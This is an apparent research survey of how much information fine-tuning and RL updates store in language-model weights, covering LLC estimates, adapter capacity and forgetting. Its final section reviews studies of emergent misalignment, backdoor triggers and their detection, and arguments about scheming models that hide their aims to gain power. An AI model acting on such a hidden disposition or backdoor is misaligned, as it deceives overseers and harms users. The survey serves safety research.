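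Part of this close fit may arise because both quantities generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the rounding against the training step gives similar curves. Results for other kinds of compression were weaker. Higher LLCs mostly went with less tolerance for low-rank approximation, though the relation leveled off late in training for the largest model. The results for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

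### What the estimates miss

Nobody can calculate V(ε) exactly for a large language model. Researchers instead let the weights wander randomly near the trained values w*, with a pull toward lower loss, and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

The setting nβ controls how strongly the loss restricts the weights. With k quadratic constraints, the average loss rises by k/(2nβ), so the formula gives k/2.

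For Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and got estimates in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. By the formula, an estimate of 100 at this setting means the loss rose by an average of 3.3 as sampling moved the weights, enough to divide the probability of a typical correct token by 28. This increase is far larger than the tiny errors that define λ.

An estimate made at a large error ε leaves out the looser constraints, which have no effect until ε is small enough. For example, if the loss is a² + 0.000001b², with b between −1 and 1, then at ε = 0.0001 b can take any value in that range, and the volume shrinks with ε as if there were only one constraint. Both constraints count only when ε is well below 0.000001.

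Urdshals and colleagues call the estimates unrealistic for large networks and recommend comparing them only within one model at fixed settings. Their theory suggests that each weight needs about (λ/D) log2(1/ε) bits, where D is the number of weights. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, an estimate of λ in the hundreds would mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but their rounding method uses at least 1.6 bits. The experiments support the trend but not the absolute values.

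The theory also describes the minimum of a loss, while a behavior is often defined as a score above a threshold. As in the dimension-counting argument, the weights can then move a little in every direction without crossing the threshold, so the volume stops shrinking as ε approaches zero and the formula gives λ = 0. Wang and Murfet point out that changing the data also changes the LLC of the same weights.

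### A coefficient for an edit

The LLC of a fine-tuned model also reflects everything the model learned before fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's LLC may not solve this, since the base model is usually not at a minimum of the fine-tuning loss. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or RL.

In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) come closer to a coefficient for an edit. They freeze the base model and apply the theory only to the weights of a LoRA adapter in one layer. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume the network outputs a single number that responds linearly to the update.

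The coefficient λ depends on the frozen network. Suppose a rank-1 adapter changes only the top left entry of a 2×2 matrix. If the data make all four entries matter, λ is 1.5. If the top right entry never affects the output, λ is 1 because there is one fewer constraint. The adapter and the update are the same in both cases.

The coefficient also depends on the size of the adapter. If the data make every entry matter, an existing formula for products of two matrices applies. For a rank-1 update to a 4,096×4,096 matrix, it gives:

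| LoRA rank | Trainable numbers | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 4,095.5 |
| 16 | 131,072 | 34,780 |

The final ΔW is the same in both rows, but the second coefficient is more than eight times as large. The 15 unused directions still add to the coefficient, because small changes to both B and A would multiply into a visible change in the output. On average, each trainable number in these directions adds about a quarter to λ, compared with about a half for those in the direction the update uses. The LLC therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of adapter.

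### Estimating the volume directly

One can also estimate the volume itself rather than how fast it shrinks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define a network's *local volume* as the probability that random initial weights would fall in the region around the network's weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. Like Gan and Isola's solution density, local volume is defined at a finite tolerance and can be converted into a description length, here for the whole network's behavior.

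Scherlis and Belrose's method picks random directions in weight space and finds how far the weights can move in each before the outputs change too much. The region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is that distance and n is the number of dimensions. With millions of weights, the average depends almost entirely on a few rare directions with very large r, and random sampling nearly always misses them. They reduce the problem by favoring directions in which the network seems less sensitive, but they don't know how close the result is to the true volume.

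For Pythia-31M, the estimated volume was one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, more than storing every weight at 32 bits would take. Either the volume estimate is much too low, or the distribution of initial weights is a poor basis for describing trained ones.

Changes in the volume were more informative than its absolute size. The volume shrank as Pythia-31M trained, as expected if the network was storing more. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images. This classifier had a smaller volume than a normally trained one, even when they measured the volume without the images it had learned to get wrong.

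For Pythia-31M, the volume shrank roughly like ε^(n/2), as if every weight were a separate constraint. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this comes from measuring changes in the outputs instead of the loss, or from using the distribution of initial weights. The sampling method may also be a cause. In almost any random direction, the outputs change quadratically with distance, so the radius r is proportional to √ε and rⁿ to ε^(n/2), even if only a few directions matter. The method may therefore be unable to detect the redundancy that the LLC is meant to measure.

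The research group EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tried it on language models deliberately trained to misbehave. The researchers expected these models to be more sensitive than well-behaved ones to noise in their weights, and so to have smaller volumes. The misbehaving models were slightly less sensitive on average, and volume distinguished the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the models' internal activations instead of their weights distinguished them much better.

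EleutherAI also tested whether small volumes could identify unusual inputs. The method scored 0.38 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. After these results, the group said it had no plans to continue the work.

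## How much storage does a learned behavior use?

Suppose we train a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters to apply one random letter cipher, whose key takes about 88 bits to specify. The adapter could hold tens of millions of bits. Training stores the key in it, and probably also some details of the example texts. The behavior needs little more than the key. Learning the cipher may or may not reduce the room left for the model's other abilities. These amounts can differ by a factor of nearly a million, so we need to specify which one we mean when we say how much storage the cipher uses.

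### Measuring capacity with random tokens

*Capacity* is the most information that a set of trainable weights can be made to store. Ordinary text is a poor way to measure it, because a model can predict a sentence well either by having stored it or by knowing English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters.

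They drew sequences of 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, with every token equally likely. Each token takes log2 2,048 = 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits, and no code can do better on average without information about that particular sequence. Arithmetic coding with a trained model takes −log2 p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives the sequence x. The stored information is the saving:

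stored bits = max(0, 704 + log2 p(x))

If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding the sequence takes 2 bits per token, or 128 bits in total. The other 576 bits must be in the weights that training changed. As a check, Tan and colleagues tested random sequences that weren't in the adapters' training data, and found that the adapters shortened the encoding by less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

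The experiment measured the adapter's capacity by giving it more and more sequences until the total number of bits it stored stopped growing. An adapter with 197,000 parameters stored about 620,000 bits when given 2,048 sequences and 653,000 bits when given 8,192. The larger set contained four times as much information, but the adapter stored only 5% more bits, so the average fell from 303 bits per sequence to 80.

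A model can store some of a token's bits without outputting that token. If the correct token has a probability of 1/16, the weights have stored 7 of its 11 bits, but another token may still be more probable. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LoRA Remembers?* that a probability above one half guarantees the correct token when the model always picks the most probable one.

The method can also miss information, so its figures are lower bounds. Before training, a small model pretrained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits to encode an average random sequence, because it assigned higher probability to text resembling English. Savings counted only below 704 bits, so training first had to remove the extra 461. In one run on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 6,400 sequences, the adapter learned what random tokens look like in general, but no sequence got below 704 bits, so the measured storage was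 zero.

### Equal parameter counts, unequal storage

On a model with 2.2 million parameters, Tan and colleagues found:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward (MLP) layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
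| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| 190 vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Even after 256,000 steps, the LoRA figures were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of the training time.

The result for the full model is close to earlier ones. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained from scratch, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. But the figure varies between settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for small models that memorized random labels.

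The number format has little effect on how much information each parameter holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage space added only 9% more information. The format may matter more for very small updates. Morris and colleagues found that for updates of less than a kilobyte, TinyLoRA performed best with 32-bit numbers, even when the total number of bytes was the same.

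The location of the parameters matters much more. With about 37,000 parameters each, the feed-forward adapter stored 50% more than the attention adapter. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because a feed-forward layer changes the model's internal state at each token directly, while attention works through averages over earlier tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53, but the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate there, so better settings might narrow the gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a similar gap in ordinary fine-tuning, where adapters on attention layers did worse than feed-forward adapters of about the same size.

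Storage also grows faster than the rank. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplies the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23.

The frozen network limits the adapter too, though not in the way one might expect. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a randomly initialized network, it stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the network pretrained on Wikipedia. It looks as if the adapter needs the features that pretraining creates. But the random network's output scores were too small. Its largest possible score was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 tokens near zero, so even the best update could give the right token a probability of only

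e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 2%

This saves at most about half of the 11 bits. Tan and colleagues then added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores. With this addition, the adapter on the random network stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 stored by the adapter on the pretrained network.

Pretraining therefore did not let the model store more random data. An older experiment in *Memorization for Good* (2023) had suggested the opposite. A pretrained GPT-2 could memorize random data with only 1,000 trainable coordinates, while a randomly initialized model could not do so efficiently. Output scale may explain part of that difference too, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the scale corrected.

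A typical rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. That is an eighth of the adapter's file size, but about five times the size of David and colleagues' compressed mathematics adapter.

### What SFT and RL put into the weights

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter stores during ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't designed to fill it. They trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. They used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Accuracy on new problems rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods.

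An adapter makes the correct answers to its training problems more probable, partly because it has learned to add and partly because it has stored those answers. Only the ability to add helps with new problems, so Tan and colleagues isolated the effect of storage by subtracting the improvement on 2,000 new problems from the improvement on the training problems. In case one set of problems was easier than the other, they also subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other additions.

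This left about 193 bits for SFT and 57 for RL. The ratio of roughly three is uncertain because each method had only three runs, and the SFT controls alone had a standard deviation of 36 bits. Both amounts are small compared with the adapter's capacity, which is 4.4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. SFT used about 1/23,000 of that capacity to store details of the examples. These figures exclude what the adapters learned about addition in general.

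The difference was much clearer for planted secrets. In another task, the model read a short personnel record and answered a question about it. Among the training examples, Tan and colleagues hid questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers were random numbers that appeared only as training targets. Adapters trained with either SFT or RL answered all the ordinary questions correctly. The SFT adapters stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones, while the RL adapters stored none.

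SFT stored much more of a secret when the training set repeated it. An eight-digit secret contains 26.4 bits. After three passes over the data, SFT had stored 4.5 of those bits if the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 if it appeared four times and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times.

SFT stored about 110 bits of two-digit secrets in one version of the experiment and 570 bits of eight-digit secrets in the other, only because the secrets were in the data. The behavior needed none of this information, since the ordinary questions didn't depend on the secrets, so the amount that training stores is a poor estimate of how much the behavior requires.

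### One bit per answer

One reason to expect RL to store less than SFT is that the two supply different amounts of information during training. In SFT, each target token supplies −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand, so an unexpected answer can supply hundreds of bits. In RL with a reward of 0 or 1, the only outside information is whether the model's own answer was right, which is at most one bit however long the answer is.

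More exactly, k sampled answers to one prompt supply at most k × H bits, where

H = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2 (1 − q)

and q is the share of answers that earn the reward. If half of the answers are right, H is 1. If 1% or 99% are right, it is only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise.

Thinking Machines Lab applied this bound to an RL run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers per problem, where the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for the model they used, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. In SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, and from then on they learned more slowly. Both results fit the argument, but the RL result would look the same if the behavior needed few bits.

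The bound also limits the description length of an RL update. Anyone with the base model, the training code, the problems and the random seed could reproduce the run exactly from the list of rewards, provided the hardware gives identical results. For this run, the list takes up at most 40 kilobytes, even if the update changes every weight.

The planted secrets test the bound more directly, and they show that it is often far from the real limit. During training, the model gave 1,536 answers to the question about each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, so the bound allowed up to 1,536 bits for a secret of 6.6 bits. One of these secrets came up in 10 of the answers. At that rate, the rewards could have supplied 87 bits, and a learner that kept a perfect record of them would have known the secret after the first match. Yet RL reduced the number of bits needed to encode the secret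 by only 0.48.

Tan and colleagues present the secrets as an example of the one-bit limit. For the two-digit secrets, the constraint was more likely the learning algorithm, which made little use of the rewards it got. The learning rate for RL was a tenth of the rate for SFT, and a penalty for drifting from the original model may also have limited learning. The eight-digit secrets are a better example of the one-bit limit. The model never guessed one correctly, and 384 wrong guesses rule out very few of the 90 million possibilities.

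In the addition task, RL stored details of its examples. The model could already solve most of the problems, so it wrote the correct answers many times, and each reward reinforced a complete answer. The one-bit limit applies to what RL can learn about answers the model doesn't know, so RL can still strengthen an answer the model already gives.

This helps explain how so little information can change a model so much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in SFT concern details that don't matter for it. If so, RL should work well when the base model is only a few bits away from the behavior and fail when it is far away, as in learning a language from scratch. Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for why TinyLoRA works better with RL than with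 SFT, but on-policy distillation also succeeds with a dense signal, which suggests that a dense signal isn't harmful in itself.

Learning a behavior may also take more parameters than storing it. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that first trains a model with no limit on its trainable parameters, then uses that model as a teacher to train a small TinyLoRA update that compresses to a few kilobytes.

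### What other abilities lose

A new behavior could push out something the model already knew, an effect we can call *displacement*. If weights hold a limited number of bits and all of them are in use, anything new must replace something old. The clearest evidence for this comes from very small models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both models on Spanish, penalizing each for changing its predictions on text it had generated.

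The model with less pretraining got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the model with more pretraining could improve at one language only by losing some of its ability in the other. Among models of different sizes with the same initial performance, larger ones forgot less. This is what we would expect if the heavily trained small models were nearly full.

Most forgetting probably has a different cause, though. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models up to a million invented facts, each placing a fictional location in a real country. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 percentage points with a million realistic names, but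 by no more than 4 with random identifiers.

The two sets contained the same number of facts, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. The model also had more than enough capacity. If the answers came from about 200 countries, a million facts would contain at most 7.6 million bits, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size Kaplan and colleagues mainly used, could hold about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter.

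Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference. Suppose a matrix stores a fact by responding to an input direction k, which represents the place, with an output direction u, which represents the country. Learning a new fact adds a rank-1 piece proportional to ukᵀ. For an old place with direction h, this shifts the output by an amount proportional to k·h, the overlap between the two places. The model represents Bergadena much like a real city, so learning that it is in Greece also shifts the output for Milan toward Greece. With 10,000 facts, they tested four kinds of names whose average similarity to real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. Accuracy on old facts fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

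Interference also depends on how the model learns. In an experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The number of bits stored therefore doesn't alone determine how much other abilities degrade.

The number of trainable parameters doesn't determine how much a model forgets either. When Biderman and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, it forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science after training with a rank-64 LoRA, and 41.4% after full fine-tuning. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a much smaller model learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning but forgot more.

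A model can still store information about a fact after its scores on that fact drop. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model 20 invented facts one after another. The model ended up answering 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts correctly when training only repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training used varied examples. But even for facts on which the model now failed every question, a statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training, so much of the apparent displacement was a loss of access to information the model still stored.

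Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) seem to have come closest, in *In-Cell Learning*, to measuring how many bits of old information a model loses when it learns something new. They used models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, and moved each weight only so far that rounding would return it to its original value. In their most efficient setting, the model stored 911 bits of new facts for each one-point rise in its perplexity on unrelated text. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.) They also found that each update reduced, by a roughly constant factor, how far the weights could still move without rounding to a different value. Neither result measures how much old information was lost.

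None of these experiments measures displacement in bits, and there may be no experiment that does. Marek and colleagues measure it as prediction error, and most of the others use test scores. To measure it directly, researchers could test how many random bits a model can store without losing its existing abilities, then add the behavior and test again. The difference between the two results would be the storage the behavior used.

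For a small behavior, that difference would be hard to detect. The capacity of Tan and colleagues' full 2.2-million-parameter model varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16 bits per parameter, or about 44 kilobytes in total. To detect a one-kilobyte behavior, researchers would need thousands of runs or a much less noisy method.

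## What do the measures say about hidden or harmful dispositions?

Researchers have applied some of these measures to harmful traits as well as skills. Betley and colleagues discovered the best-studied of these traits by accident when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to programming. These answers ranged from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misbehavior caused by training on narrow bad examples.

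### Misalignment from one direction

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can produce the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it by training one such adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter for one attention or feed-forward matrix of this model has at most 18,944 trainable numbers, about one for every 780,000 weights in the model. The change to the weights isn't necessarily small in norm, though, because their scaling setting multiplied BA by 256.

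*Emergent misalignment on a budget*, a June 2025 experiment, misaligned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by training a LoRA adapter on only one layer. A fixed vector derived from the adapter reproduced only part of the effect when added to an untrained copy of the model.

All of these results depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. Usually a second language model acts as a judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are rescored with a different judge or threshold, and that this rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

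Rao and colleagues found a further problem in the training data: the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, forty examples of safe advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. Once they evened out the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. The quick and lasting recovery came largely from the difference in length, so it is weak evidence that the edit was shallow. Rao and colleagues also could not reproduce the abrupt turn in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment.

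### More directions, less misalignment

One might expect a trait that needs only one direction to appear at least as strongly when training can use more. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at several LoRA ranks and asked it eight general questions many times:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
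|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

With full fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the answers were misaligned. Part of the decline occurred because models trained at higher ranks answered more often with code, which leaves fewer answers that could express a broad misalignment. But among coherent prose answers, the rate also fell, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. The model wrote insecure code more often as rank increased, though unevenly. The research group FAR.AI also found, in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, that performance on the training task improved with rank.

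Drake and Eberstadt propose that the model already contains a direction associated with a misaligned character, or *persona*. A low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the coding flaws on their own, so training strengthens this direction, which also makes insecure code more probable. With a higher-rank update, the model can learn the flaws separately from the persona.

The pattern doesn't always hold. In models of the same family with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the share of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt reduced the Qwen2.5-32B update to its strongest directions, misalignment rose steadily with the number of directions they kept. A similar trait can therefore depend on one direction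 per matrix in one update and on many in another.

They also tested the length of the update by repeating full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty on the squared distance from the base weights. The misaligned share stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. So forcing the update to be short did not have the same effect as forcing it to be low-rank. They did only one run at each penalty strength, and the experiment can't show whether a penalty would remove misalignment in cases where full fine-tuning does produce it.

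Researchers also use update length and stability to compare narrow and broad misalignment. A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. By Drake and Eberstadt's account, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broadly misaligned solution has lower loss and is more stable. Comparing losses at equal update length measures how much the loss falls per unit of movement in the weights. Stability, much like local volume, measures how far the weights can then vary before the behavior degrades. Neither measure counts directions or bits, and rescaling the network can change both.

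In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a narrow solution by training one model on one domain with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Drake and Eberstadt did get a narrow solution from full fine-tuning on insecure code, so how easily training finds one probably depends on the model and the data.

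### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Such a rare exception seems like it should need only a small edit, and a theorem in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, January 2026) supports this. Evans and Tanner derived the smallest change to one layer that alters a network's output on some inputs and preserves it on others.

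Let each column of Z be what the layer receives for one input, and let the matching column of D be the change needed in what the layer passes on. The update then has to satisfy

ΔW Z = D

When a solution exists, the smallest one is ΔW = DZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The columns of D are zero for all inputs whose output should stay the same. If the output should change on k inputs, D has at most k nonzero columns, so

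rank(ΔW) ≤ k

For example, suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for an ordinary input and (1, 1) for a triggered one. Adding d times the second number to the layer's output changes the output by d on the triggered input only, and this edit has rank 1. If the triggered input is (1, 0.1) instead, the rank is still 1, but the edit must be ten times as large to produce the same change, because the two inputs are more similar.

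The theorem covers a fixed list of k inputs. A trigger phrase can occur in countless texts, so k could be very large, and the rank stays low only if the phrase affects the layer's inputs in a similar way each time. The proof also assumes that, near the current output, each change in the final output corresponds to exactly one change at the layer. This doesn't strictly hold for language models, where the formula is only a local approximation.

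Trained edits can also be longer than the minimum. Evans and Tanner trained one layer at a time in a five-layer network to change a single answer. With a light penalty on length, the edits were 1.3 to 3.9 times as long as the theoretical minimum.

In language models, the most visible trace of a backdoor may lie outside the weights that make it work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored how strongly the changes that fine-tuning made to early-layer weights acted on each token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with under 400 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But after Khilar restored every examined weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

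The raw scores were nearly useless on their own. Two unrelated, harmless updates gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so the scores mostly reflected the base model. Khilar had to compare each suspect model with several harmless fine-tuned ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that weight-based and activation-based methods fail on different backdoors, and that a harmless model trained on the same prompts can show the trigger just as clearly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), full fine-tuning left clearer traces in the activations than LoRA did, but the LoRA backdoors were also weaker.

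The broadest comparison of footprints is for image classifiers. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) covers ten kinds of backdoor attack on four sets of images. It measures how much the trigger changes the image, how clearly triggered images separate from ordinary ones inside the network, and how much the backdoor concentrates in a few influential channels (the parts of a layer that each respond to one visual pattern).

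No attack had the smallest footprint in the image, the internal features and the parameters at once. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave a larger footprint in the parameters, but the rank correlation was only −0.28. Footprints in the internal features and in the parameters tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.42. So there is a modest tradeoff between some of the measures, but an attack doesn't have to leave a fixed total amount of evidence across them.

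None of these parameter measures counts changed weights, directions or bits, and their results can conflict. For example, one attack used a single channel in each layer. On one set of images, its largest response to the trigger was 413, compared with at most 14.3 for the other attacks. By another measure, which averages over channels, several other attacks had larger footprints than this one.

### From a small edit to a likely one

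Size also comes up in debates over whether AIs might come to hide their aims. Some argue that training would be likely to produce a hidden disposition because it would have a small footprint and so use little of the model's capacity. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses arguments of this kind about *schemers*, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later.

The size of the footprint depends on the base model. Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona direction already separated misaligned from aligned answers fairly well before post-training, so a rank-1 update could work by strengthening something already present. A trigger that is a random 64-bit password typically takes about 64 bits to specify regardless of the base model, but a condition such as "when nobody is checking" might take far fewer if the model already has the concept.

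The second step, from a small edit to a small burden on the model, is plausible for storage. At two bits per weight, 64 bits would fill 32 weights out of billions. But we can measure the damage to other abilities only by testing them before and after. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code, the share of coherent answers rose with LoRA rank but was only 59% after full fine-tuning, so the damage didn't steadily rise or fall with the number of directions. Khilar's backdoored models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, roughly as well as before. A disposition can also require extra computation every time the model runs, which the size of a weight edit doesn't measure. *Scheming AIs* gives the additional reasoning a schemer would have to do as a reason to expect fewer schemers.

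The last step requires the probability that training finds the edit. A 40-bit edit takes little storage, but random search finds it only about once in a trillion tries. This probability must be compared with those of other edits that would earn the same reward. If an honest disposition took 45 bits, random search would find the 40-bit edit 32 times as often. *Scheming AIs* suggests that schemers and other models may differ only slightly in simplicity. Training follows gradients instead of sampling at random, so the result also depends on whether each small step toward the disposition improves performance.

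Emergent misalignment is probably the best evidence for the inference. The training examples didn't require broad misbehavior, but training produced it, apparently because strengthening an existing direction was an easy way to fit the data. Before fine-tuning, pushing the model along the persona direction reduced its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. The slope for secure code was −0.37, so much of this advantage wasn't specific to the flaws. Scheming could have a similar advantage. Many different goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, so training wouldn't have to find one particular goal. If the model already understood deception and its own situation, the remaining change to its weights could be small.

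The same experiments also provide the best evidence against it. Full fine-tuning can reach every update that rank-1 LoRA can, including the short edit that misaligned 10.4% of the answers. But starting from the same weights and using the same data, it found a different edit, which misaligned 0.3%. Once the model had learned the coding flaws another way, moving along the persona direction barely affected the loss. A short edit is therefore likely to appear only if it helps with the training task more than the other available edits do.

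Scheming also has requirements unrelated to size. According to *Scheming AIs*, the model's goals must extend far enough into the future to include a chance at power, and performing well must protect those goals from further training. The expected gain must also be worth more than what the model could get by pursuing its goals right away. The backdoor studies provide little evidence that training would produce such a disposition by itself, because researchers deliberately trained the backdoors into the models.

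A small footprint weakens the argument that a hidden disposition would take up too much room to arise. To estimate how likely such a disposition is to arise, researchers would need to repeat realistic training many times without planting the behavior and count how often it appears. Drake and Eberstadt did this on a small scale for emergent misalignment, with four full fine-tuning runs on insecure code. The share of misaligned responses stayed near zero in every run. For a hidden disposition, the count would also depend on whether the tests could detect it.
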